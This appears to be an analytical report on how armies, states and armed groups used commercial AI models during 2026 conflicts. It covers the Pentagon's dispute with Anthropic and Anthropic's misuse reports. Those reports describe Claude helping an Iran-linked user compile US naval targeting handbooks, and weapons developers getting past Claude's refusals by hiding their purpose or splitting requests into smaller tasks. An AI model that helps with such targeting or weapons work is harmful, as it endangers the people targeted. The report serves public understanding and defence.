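The appeals court also reasoned that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic never changed the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The training of any large language model could do the same. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the ruling could in principle apply to OpenAI or Google if either had a dispute with the Pentagon.

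Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was apparently still pending in early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can make contractors remove Claude from defence work, but the California injunction blocks the wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

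Other parts of the government remain customers. Anthropic has opened Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding security flaws, to vetted public-sector teams in the United States, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how serious they were or how many had been fixed.

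Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. It also raised $81.3 billion in a record stock-market listing on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a small firm with the Pentagon as its main customer probably could not.

### Why the military kept using Claude

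Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out, so the use of Claude in the first strikes on Iran did not breach it. Anthropic had also offered to keep its models available during any transition. The Pentagon missed the deadline, announcing on 5 October, more than seven months after the order, that it had stopped using the company's products.

Dependence on a single supplier caused much of the delay. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake. Palantir had also built Claude into Maven. Replacing a model there means testing whether the new one reads the same data correctly and gives usable answers, and staff would have had to do this during a war. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that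 these models "are not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said on 10 September that Palantir's work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the whole transition was complete. The BBC's sources, who included former officials and contractors, said the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September, and several described it as part of Maven. The unfinished 10 per cent might explain some of the difference. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and some of the contractors may have had a stake in the old system.

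By November, in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael claimed only that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That does not match the California record, in which only two restrictions remained when the talks failed, so he may have meant earlier or commercial terms.

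### Volunteers in Ukraine

Some companies have sought a role in a war rather than set limits on their involvement. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022 and offered the company's help. In February 2023 he told Reuters that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The claim promoted the company, and no independent source has verified it.

Clearview AI, an American firm that matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, gave Ukraine free access to its service in March 2022. Its database included more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, which made it useful for identifying Russian soldiers, dead and alive. Time magazine reported in late 2023 that more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials were using the service. The company said that nobody should rely on its matches alone to identify a person,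 but it could not check whether soldiers at roadblocks followed that advice.

Both firms gained combat experience to show other customers, and Ukraine got tools it might not have been able to buy. Ukraine also became dependent on private companies that could later change their terms, although neither firm appears to have withdrawn its tools.

### Models that nobody can take back

A supplier's power over a customer depends heavily on where the software runs. Microsoft could switch off services in its own data centres. Anthropic could stop updating Claude but could not access the copy on classified networks. The publisher of an open-weight model has even less control, since it cannot recall the files.

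Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no practical way to stop them. The researchers described ChatBIT in a paper, which is not evidence that any unit used it in the field.

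Later evidence points to Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed procurement notices, patents and research papers and found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, but does not prove that the system works or that soldiers have it. Still, China now has capable models of its own, so its military would now lose little if an American company stopped publishing its model weights.

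After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron among the replacements, alongside products from xAI, OpenAI and Google (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). An army that holds a model's files itself can keep using the model even if the supplier stops working with it.

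### Whether refusal achieves anything

Defenders of military contracts often argue that refusal only moves the work to a rival. Past cases support much of this argument. Palantir replaced Google, Unit 8200 took its data elsewhere, and several companies replaced Anthropic. Shyam Sankar of Palantir said that replacing Anthropic had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He sells the platform, so his claim is weak evidence, but no one has identified a mission that the change delayed.

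The argument is weaker for the specific uses a company refused. The Pentagon has replaced Claude for sorting intelligence, a use Anthropic was willing to support. But there is no public evidence that a rival's model has since been used for mass surveillance of Americans or to run a fully autonomous weapon. Either could have happened in secret, or the military may not have wanted them yet.

A company's refusal can also change contract terms, though the evidence is less direct. The Pentagon had insisted on unrestricted lawful use, but then signed a contract with OpenAI that at least mentions both of Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording after public criticism that was unlikely to have arisen without the dispute. The contract's wording is full of conditions, but it goes further than Hegseth's standard clause required.

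The length of the delay depended on how much the customer relied on the supplier. Unit 8200 began moving its archive within days, while the Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude. A second refusal would probably cause less delay, because the Pentagon has since spread its work across several suppliers. Anthropic's stand therefore weakened the position of the next company that wants to set limits, and the government's reaction may have weakened it further. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former senior officials warned that companies would avoid safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

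The clearest gain is in public knowledge. The 2018 protest exposed Google's work on Maven, Microsoft confirmed parts of a report about a secret surveillance archive, and the Anthropic lawsuits put contract terms and private emails on the record. Without the lawsuits, outsiders would not know that the limits on Claude were not technically enforced.

Because suppliers compete, one company's refusal has little effect on what an army can do, as the ecosystem model would predict. A limit shared by all the leading companies would be harder to avoid, and some employees have pushed for one. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked in February for restrictions like Anthropic's on the company's Gemini models. In March, staff from Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google signed with the Pentagon anyway. Even a shared limit would cover only the models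 that companies still control, and the Pentagon could use open-weight models instead if it accepted weaker performance.

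## Governments using commercial AI models for wartime spying and sabotage

States and people working for them have used commercial AI models through ordinary accounts, often in breach of the maker's rules, to spy on wartime enemies and on their own citizens. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and gives each group a number beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". It also describes missile software written in Yemen and a criminal trade in stolen access to models.

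### An Iranian guide to the US Navy

GTG-30005 is a Claude user whom Anthropic links to Iran. The user wanted recommendations of US naval targets in the region. Claude helped write software that gathered public information and compiled it into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. These included a list of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and an inventory of websites that revealed naval movements. Claude also collected information about known security flaws in equipment used on ships.

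Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, points out that much of the material came from open sources and that Claude automated the work of collecting, analysing and packaging it. Thousands of captions that each name one sailor may together come close to a crew list. Anthropic's chief executive had raised much the same worry about mass surveillance of Americans.

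Anthropic banned the account and informed government authorities. Its report does not name any ships or indicate whether Iran used the handbooks in an attack. A missile crew needs a ship's current position, so the ship-tracking software could have mattered more than the lists, but Anthropic does not say how accurate or recent the ship positions were. The same account wrote software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a platform that tracks people by their number plates and phones, so the user is more likely to have worked for the state than to have been a sympathiser acting alone.

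During the war, American staff reportedly used Claude inside Maven to plan strikes on Iran. Both sides therefore seem to have used Claude, although Anthropic does not say when the Iranian account was active, and some of its activity may have come before the war.

Claude benefited the two sides unequally because the US military used it alongside classified intelligence, while the Iranian user apparently relied on public websites. Anthropic also had much more control over the unwanted Iranian user than over the military. It could examine the Iranian user's activity and close the account, but it could not see the military's work in the same way.

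### Russian spies and drone makers

GTG-20006 is an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The company says its findings are consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments have linked to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 wanted the correspondence of Ukrainian and European officials and was particularly interested in military drones.

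People chose the targets, reviewed what the group stole and adjusted the instructions for its AI agents. The agents researched potential victims, built and maintained the group's tools, carried out parts of some break-ins and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government with no obvious connection to the war in Ukraine.

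Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations, including some that the group had only planned to attack or had only examined from outside. The count is also imprecise, because Anthropic writes in the same report that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

The most militarily valuable item stolen may have been a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The group reverse-engineered the system over several days and recovered its design, its list of parts and details of an unannounced product. Theft can shorten the time Russia needs to copy Ukrainian drone software, and AI might shorten it further. Anthropic does not say where the drone company was based or whether any Russian manufacturer received the results.

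When security products start detecting a malicious program, hackers normally have to spend time and money on a new version. GTG-20006 had agents that watched for such detections and rebuilt the program until security products no longer recognised it. Anthropic's main claim about this case is that AI has shifted this burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory", but it publishes no figures on how long the group needed before or after it adopted AI. The group was probably highly capable already, so the case shows a strong actor working faster and is little evidence of what a weak one could do.

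Part of this account has outside support from a report Microsoft had published in July on a part of the campaign aimed at hotel guests.

A separate team in Russia used Claude to build drone software. The team planned a swarm with a model that could choose people as targets and order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic believes the team were freelancers and could not verify their claim to have defence ministry funding. The company reports tests in simulation and on circuit boards, but no flights.

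### CyberAv3ngers and the attacks on freezers and water plants

CyberAv3ngers is the online name of an Iranian group that attacks industrial equipment. The security company Recorded Future calls it GreenJuliett. France says the name is a cover for Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

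In 2023 and 2024, CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made control devices at American water plants and other sites. It left political messages but caused little disruption, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times article. The attacks needed little skill. The security firm Dragos, which tracks a group that largely overlaps with CyberAv3ngers, described "trivial compromises of exposed devices" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OT/ICS cyber threats escalate as geopolitical conflicts intensify* (2025)). OpenAI banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers in October 2024, after its members used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write hacking scripts.

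In 2026 hackers did far more damage, though it is not certain that one group was responsible for all of it.

| Date | Target | Effect | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A food plant in Israel | Ruined freezer compressors, production stopped for over a week | Cyber Isnaad Front, an Iranian front |
| August | Freezers at six or more US military grocery stores | Equipment failures, cause not publicly established | Iran, without high confidence |
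| August | More than 30 water utilities in Minnesota | Little public detail | Hackers linked to Iran |
| October | About 700 food businesses in France | Tens of millions of euros in spoiled food, at least 15 fires | Shahid Kaveh, according to France |
| November | Food shops in ten other European countries | Spoiled food | No official attribution |

The evidence for the American cases is thin. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* gives the number of Minnesota utilities but no source for it. Proto Thema, a Greek news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says operators at small Midwestern water plants temporarily lost access to their controls. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* relays a Reuters report that the Pentagon was treating the failures at military stores as suspected hacking.

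AI would have helped most in the May attack. Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm Profero investigated it, told NPR that the hackers went from trying out the system to fully understanding it remarkably quickly. "It wasn't human," he said of the number of settings they tried (KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026)). However, an ordinary program without AI can also try many settings quickly. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), published in July, found no direct evidence of AI in the attack.

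The hackers' knowledge of refrigeration is harder to explain than their speed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending commands to industrial equipment has been easy for years, but that few hackers know which commands will destroy it. A language model or an engineer could have supplied some of that knowledge. Sanam Vakil of the think tank Chatham House told the Financial Times that Iran is "a country of engineers".

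The attack in France took less expertise. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) calls the method trivial and blames poorly protected equipment. Cybersecurity experts also told Reuters that the hack seemed easy (Satter and Stargardter, *La France accuse l'Iran d'être à l'origine des cyberattaques contre des réfrigérateurs*). Hackers changed the temperature at three cold stores used by the French blood service, but independent monitoring, a basic precaution, caught the change before any blood products spoiled.

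France publicly blamed Shahid Kaveh on 9 November. Acento's *Francia convoca al embajador iraní por los ciberataques contra sistemas de refrigeración* describes the main evidence. Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' infrastructure, recognised techniques that the unit had used since at least April, and noted that a propaganda outlet linked to the unit had covered the attack by 13 October. None of this is conclusive, since hackers can plant traces of a language and copy techniques. French intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish.

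Iran denies responsibility. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the supermarket attacks on 4 November, but their video contained only what the press had already reported. DomainTools Investigations says that nobody has independently verified either their claim or France's accusation. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, thought the targets looked more like ones Russia would choose and suggested that another state might have hired the Iranians.

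France also lists Cyber Isnaad Front among Shahid Kaveh's names, according to Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii*. If that is right, the unit that ruined the Israeli compressors in May also attacked the French freezers in October.

Recorded Future found signs that GreenJuliett had set up a tool for using several AI models through one interface, according to *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026). The firm also saw traffic between servers that probably belong to the group and servers that host Claude. The traffic suggests that the group had access to Claude but does not show what the group asked it.

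Recorded Future believes GreenJuliett or an affiliate probably carried out two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But it has not independently linked the group's infrastructure to the refrigeration attacks or established whether AI played a part in them. The group's use of ChatGPT in 2024 is confirmed, but its more recent use of Claude is only inferred.

Another security company, Claroty, tried to show what AI could have contributed to the attacks. It said it had used about $6 worth of AI to repeat, in 28 minutes, six months of research on a type of refrigeration equipment that was hit. If six months means about 1,000 hours of work, AI was roughly 2,000 times faster. But people had already completed the research, so Claroty knew there was something to find and could recognise a correct answer. It also sells protection for industrial systems. The experiment makes it plausible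 that AI helped the Iranian hackers, but does not show that it did.

### One consultant and Mali's phone networks

Mali has fought jihadist armed groups since 2012. Anthropic says that one consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a national surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks.

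Lakana 360 collects calls, texts and call records. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an intelligence officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

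Claude designed the consultant's system and wrote much of its software. The finished system analyses intercepted calls with other models, which are installed on the service's own computers. Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the consultant from using Claude for further development but did not affect the system already in use. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen other users move to open models after it blocked them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

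Anthropic does not identify anyone the service found or arrested by using Lakana 360. It notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. The missing warrant check puts those people at more obvious risk than it does armed fighters.

This is the clearest example of uplift among the four cases, since one person produced something that would normally take a team of engineers. But Mali might have obtained a similar system without Claude, because private companies sell surveillance systems to governments. Anthropic's report describes one such product, apparently from an Israeli-Singaporean firm and probably meant for customers in the Gulf. Using Claude may have been cheaper for Mali and let it avoid relying on a foreign supplier that could later withdraw support.

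### What company reports leave out

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That selection is sensible for warning other companies, but it makes the report useless for estimating how common such operations are. If a hundred other Iranian users had asked Claude for help and got nothing of value, the report would still include only the one who compiled the handbooks. It may also omit successful spies, because Anthropic can report only the users it catches.

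Even when Anthropic catches a user, it sees only some of that person's AI use. For example, a Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also ran a model on a private network, where Anthropic could not read the prompts. Anthropic's conclusion that GTG-20006 used AI "at every point" is therefore well founded for the group's use of Claude, but it cannot show how well the group would have done with another model or with none.

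Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from users of Google's own model and from break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated for the victims. In principle, Google can therefore check its findings by comparing what hackers asked the model for with what they did, which Anthropic apparently cannot do. However, Google also sells security services, so its findings call for the same caution as other vendors'.

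Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but performed less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. The company has little reason to invent that weakness, so this admission deserves more trust than claims that make it look good. Anthropic also says that nobody used its newest models for these operations, apart from one case of illicit copying, but this is harder to assess because only Anthropic can check it.

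### Political decisions or better tools

Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It says individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, because the company has no comparable groups that worked without AI.

In July, Recorded Future reached the more modest conclusion that AI had very likely sped up Iranian hackers' existing work but had not given them new capabilities, and that it had helped Iran's propaganda more than its hacking. It cites a campaign in which hackers used AI to build malware quickly but still made mistakes that showed a lack of technical understanding.

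The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because AI helps some users more than others. An experienced intelligence service already knows how to break into a ministry, so AI mainly saves it time, while a lone consultant may be able to carry out a whole project that was impossible before. An average across all users would hide that difference.

Several analysts think political decisions explain the rise in attacks better than AI does. Sean Tufts of Claroty said that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking and that the attackers had "taken the gloves off". His view carries some weight because Claroty had just promoted its own $6 experiment with AI and so had a reason to emphasize AI's role. Klein makes a similar point about surveillance, saying that AI makes it cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Gil Messing of the security company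 Check Point told the Financial Times that senior Revolutionary Guard leaders would have had to approve the French attack. Potential victims usually fix a weakness once hackers have exploited it, so an attack uses up a capability that the state might want later.

The history of CyberAv3ngers fits this explanation. The group had access to ChatGPT by 2024, and France says it already had scripts for controlling industrial equipment from two manufacturers in June of that year. Yet the most destructive attacks linked to the group came only after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. AI models also improved a great deal in the two years between, so the timing cannot prove the explanation.

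If attacks fell after a lasting peace while AI kept improving, that would be strong evidence that politics matters more than AI. A ceasefire would be a poor test. CYFIRMA's *PERMANENT ATTRITION AND THE SHIFTING GREY-ZONE IN THE STRAIT OF HORMUZ* says that Iran-linked hacking tends to increase during ceasefires and negotiations, when Tehran wants to apply pressure without open retaliation. The hackers struck the Israeli food plant in the last days of a ceasefire.

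AI can affect how many targets a government's hackers reach, though politics may explain why the government attacks and whom it chooses. The best evidence comes from a Chinese espionage group that was not fighting a war. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days. The group's AI agents ran on DeepSeek and a commercial model. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the agents' software did a human tester's work faster than any person could, but still needed weaknesses to exploit.

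## Armed groups and drug cartels

The users Anthropic banned in 2026 included a weapons team in northern Yemen that had Claude write software to steer missiles. Drug cartels in Mexico and insurgents elsewhere use drones far more often than this team used anything it made, but there is little public evidence that AI guides those drones.

### The missile team in Yemen

The team had three projects, according to Anthropic: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) points out that normally only some of the world's most advanced militaries have such gliders. The plans show what the team wanted to build, but they are weak evidence of what it could build.

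Claude did work that software engineers would otherwise have done. The team ran several copies at once and gave each a job, such as writing or reviewing code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the team got others through by hiding what the software was for.

The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the team was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team ever deployed a working weapon. The company banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. However, the team had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban cut off Claude's help but did not end the project.

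Anthropic says it saw only a limited part of the programme. Early rockets often fail for reasons unrelated to software, so the failed test does not show that Claude's work was bad. The case also does not show that AI lets beginners build missiles, since Anthropic says the users in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it.

### How firmly the evidence points to the Houthis

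Anthropic does not say who the team worked for. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement, control the capital, Sanaa, and the north of Yemen, where the team was based. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* says that the company named no group and that the details only point to the Houthis. The Tom's Hardware headline *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* states the connection as fact.

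The inference of a Houthi link is strong, because a team could hardly develop three missiles and fire a rocket in Houthi territory without at least the movement's permission. It is less clear whether the team's members belonged to a Houthi military unit, worked under contract or answered to someone else. By the standards applied to the earlier cases, the use of Claude is confirmed and the Houthi link is inferred.

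The link became more sensitive in October, when missile strikes on Riyadh's airport killed 14 people and injured more than 300. TVN24's *Huti użyli modelu AI do budowy rakiet*, a Polish broadcaster's summary of a Daily Mail article, says it is unclear whether the Houthis used Claude in the strikes. It also repeats the newspaper's claim that Claude taught them to build long-range missiles that correct their own course. Anthropic's report does not support that claim, since the only test it describes apparently failed.

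The missiles' range is not evidence of AI either. Stephen N R reports in *How did Houthi missiles travel over 1,000km and breach Saudi air defences* that they flew more than 1,000 kilometres, but the Houthis had already fired a ballistic missile at the same airport in November 2017, more than five years before Anthropic released Claude. Better accuracy would be a stronger sign of AI, and TVN24 reports that the precision shocked the Saudis, but Iranian help could also explain it. Investigators would probably need to recover guidance equipment from the wreckage to tell the difference.

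### Cartel drones in Mexico

Criminal groups in Mexico began using drones about ten years ago to smuggle drugs into the United States, and later armed some of them. Between 2021 and August 2026, the conflict-data project ACLED recorded drones in armed events in 17 of Mexico's 32 states, according to Infobae's *Drones de cárteles en la frontera con EEUU* (2026). The main groups used drones to attack communities in rival territory rather than the security forces.

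Researchers at Towson University in Maryland counted about 220 security incidents involving criminal groups' drones between 2021 and 2025, according to La Nación's *Cerca de 220 incidentes con drones del crimen organizado en cinco años*. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel was responsible for 19 per cent of them and the Nueva Familia Michoacana for 12.6 per cent. More than two-thirds involved other groups or unidentified attackers. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) reports more than a thousand attacks. Definitions could account for much of the gap, since several drones bombing one village in a night may count as one incident or as several attacks.

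Drone counts at the US border are higher still, but those flights are mostly for scouting and smuggling. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that border officers had detected more than 30,000 suspicious drone flights in 2026 by mid-November, or about 3,000 a month. In July 2024, an executive at a company that sells anti-drone systems cited official data showing 37,000 sightings in nine months, or about 4,100 a month. The two figures may not count the same thing, but they are not evidence that border flights are rising steeply.

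The trend in criminal drone use inside Mexico is also disputed. Experts at a December event in Washington said it was growing. Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* noted that Mexico's defence secretary, General Ricardo Trevilla, had said in October that attacks were falling, but gave no figures and did not specify the period.

None of these accounts describes a drone that AI guided to its target. Trevilla said the drones at the border were commercial models that only capture and transmit images, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA derrubou 300 drones do narcotráfico na fronteira com o México* (2026). Mullin's list of improvements likely to attract cartels included better cameras, longer flights, resistance to jamming and heavier loads, but not AI. Many shop-bought drones can hold their position or follow a moving person automatically, and a cartel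 pilot could use those functions. They are much less advanced than the terminal guidance that both armies use in Ukraine, and there is no public evidence that cartels have that technology.

### Colombia, the Sahel and Myanmar

Colombia's defence ministry counted more than 100 drone attacks in 2024, many of them by factions that had rejected the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped explosives from drones in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023, and the conflict monitor ACLED has recorded dozens of such attacks. Drones are far more common in Myanmar, where opponents of the 2021 military coup adapted commercial models and built their own. In 2025 ACLED ranked Myanmar third in the world for recorded drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia, although its count includes the army's drones.

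These counts record drone attacks but rarely how the drones were steered, so they neither show nor rule out AI use. A pilot with a remote control can drop a grenade on an outpost without AI, so manual control is the simpler explanation unless wreckage or captured software shows otherwise.

### How military capability reaches armed groups

Most of these groups add explosives to drones that anyone can buy. Eloy Cantú Pérez de Salazar of the company Protark Tech said at the December event that cartels control much of Mexico's mining, both legal and illegal, which gives them plenty of explosives. The team in Yemen likewise planned to guide its rocket with ordinary commercial electronics.

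Members of armed groups can get training by fighting in wars elsewhere. Suat Cubukcu, one of the Towson researchers, said the war in Ukraine had encouraged Mexican traffickers, and mentioned reports that Mexican mercenaries had gone to the front to learn about drones. He called their presence alleged. Nobody has published a count of such fighters or traced a particular attack in Mexico to one of them. Many former Colombian soldiers have fought for Ukraine, so Colombia has a larger pool of possible instructors, but this doesn't show that they now work for armed groups at home.

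A state sponsor can supply an armed group with a finished weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency examined debris from a December 2023 attack on a Norwegian-flagged tanker and linked the missile to Iran, according to Associated Press' *Yemen Houthi rebels fired an Iranian missile at Norwegian-flagged ship*. A group of insurers in Norway reached a similar conclusion. Iran has also supplied the Houthis with a type of anti-aircraft missile for years, according to ABC News' *Yemen's Houthi rebels claim they shot down another US MQ-9 drone*, although Tehran denies arming them.

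Recent general-purpose AI models supply more knowledge than earlier ones. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that models from a year earlier would not have been as good at improving the software of a drone or missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic published tests of this ability alongside its report, in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The strongest models wrote working guidance software for simulated drones on the easier tasks, but some of the hardest tasks were too difficult for any model.

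The open-weight models in those tests did worse, but Anthropic warns that the gap is too small to provide safety and will eventually close. Anthropic competes with the makers of those models, so it has an interest in warning about them. But if it is right, account bans will matter less over time, because a group could run a good enough model on its own computers.

Iranian support has probably helped the Houthis much more than Claude has, because they do not have to design the missiles that Iran delivers. A language model becomes more useful to an armed group when its sponsor cannot deliver weapons. Iran has been at war since February 2026, which could give the Houthis a reason to design more of their own weapons, but nobody has shown that this motivated the Yemeni team.

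### What still holds groups back

Weapons require hardware as well as software, and Anthropic expects that low-resource groups will often still run short of materials and manufacturing equipment, however capable their AI models are. The Houthis depend mainly on smuggling for weapons and components, according to The National, so a navy can still delay a project by intercepting a shipment, even after the software is finished.

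Testing real rockets is expensive and slow. A simulated flight costs almost nothing and can be repeated immediately, but a real test uses up a rocket and may not show which part failed. Drone makers in Russia and Ukraine get results from the front every day. A group that fires one rocket every few months learns much more slowly, even if it uses an AI model to analyze the data.

Skilled people are also still necessary. The Yemeni team divided the work and decided what to do with the results. Someone who could not tell a sound design from a plausible but flawed one would get less from the same model.

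Weapons work is also hard to keep secret. Satellites and neighbours can detect a rocket launch, and every request to a commercial model leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic found the Yemeni team through these records.

The Houthis can cope with these limits better than most armed groups. *Assessing the Houthi war effort since October 2023*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites US government estimates that they controlled 20 to 24 million people in 2023. They resemble a small state more than a cartel, so their attempt to build guided missiles is weak evidence of what a gang of a few hundred could do.

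Groups may also choose not to use the technology they have. Henry Ziemer of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that cartels had shown no willingness to attack across the US border because the response would be ferocious. Cartels make their money from trade, which a war with the United States would hurt. The Jalisco cartel apparently decided against using its drones even when Mexican forces came for its leader in February.

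### Whether AI narrows the gap with states

Anthropic thinks AI will help both small groups, by giving them expertise they lacked, and states, by letting them do more with a limited number of analysts and engineers. Which side gains more depends largely on what each was missing. In the invented example below, an armed group and a state each develop a similar weapon, and AI makes the programming ten times faster. The figures show months of work for each stage, and the stages are done one after another.

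| | Programming | Parts and assembly | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group without AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Armed group with AI | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| State without AI | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| State with AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The state and the group both save nine months, but this cuts the state's total by more than half and the group's by less than a third. The group used to take about twice as long as the state and now takes three times as long. This supports the view that states gain more, since they already have the factories, test ranges and intelligence that make faster programming useful.

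The result changes if the group had no programmers, because it could never have finished the weapon without AI. With AI, it finishes in 21 months. The state is still far ahead, but an armed group doesn't need to match an army to do serious damage, and the state's airports now face a new threat. People who say AI narrows the gap usually have this situation in mind.

The Yemeni case fits neither version neatly, because the team had technical skill but used Claude to replace programmers, and their work produced no known weapon. The evidence so far therefore supports the view that states gain more, at least for complex weapons. Myanmar saw a similar pattern with simple drones that didn't depend on AI. The resistance used them effectively first, but the army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers and regained much of the advantage.

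Comparing armed groups with states also leaves out many of the people these groups attack. In Mexico, ACLED has recorded the main cartels using drones against communities in rival territory, where residents have no jammers and often no police nearby. If terminal guidance becomes cheap enough for cartels, it may affect those communities before it affects any army.

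## Hacktivists and the criminal market for AI access

Hacktivists are people or groups that break into or disrupt computer systems for a political cause. They joined the wars in Ukraine and Iran within days of the first attacks, but there is little evidence that the best-known groups rely on AI. The clearest case of activist AI use comes from outside any war and involved one person who used Claude through access stolen from paying customers.

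### Volunteers and state fronts

Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told ASIS International that the word "hacktivist" has to be "used loosely". Some groups consist mostly of volunteers, while others are little more than a name that an intelligence service uses.

Ukraine's digital minister launched the IT Army of Ukraine on 26 February 2022, two days after the Russian invasion. Its Telegram channel had 300,000 members by March but 170,000 by August 2023, according to CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*. Volunteers mainly run programs that flood Russian websites with traffic until the sites stop responding. A small team chooses the targets, according to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*.

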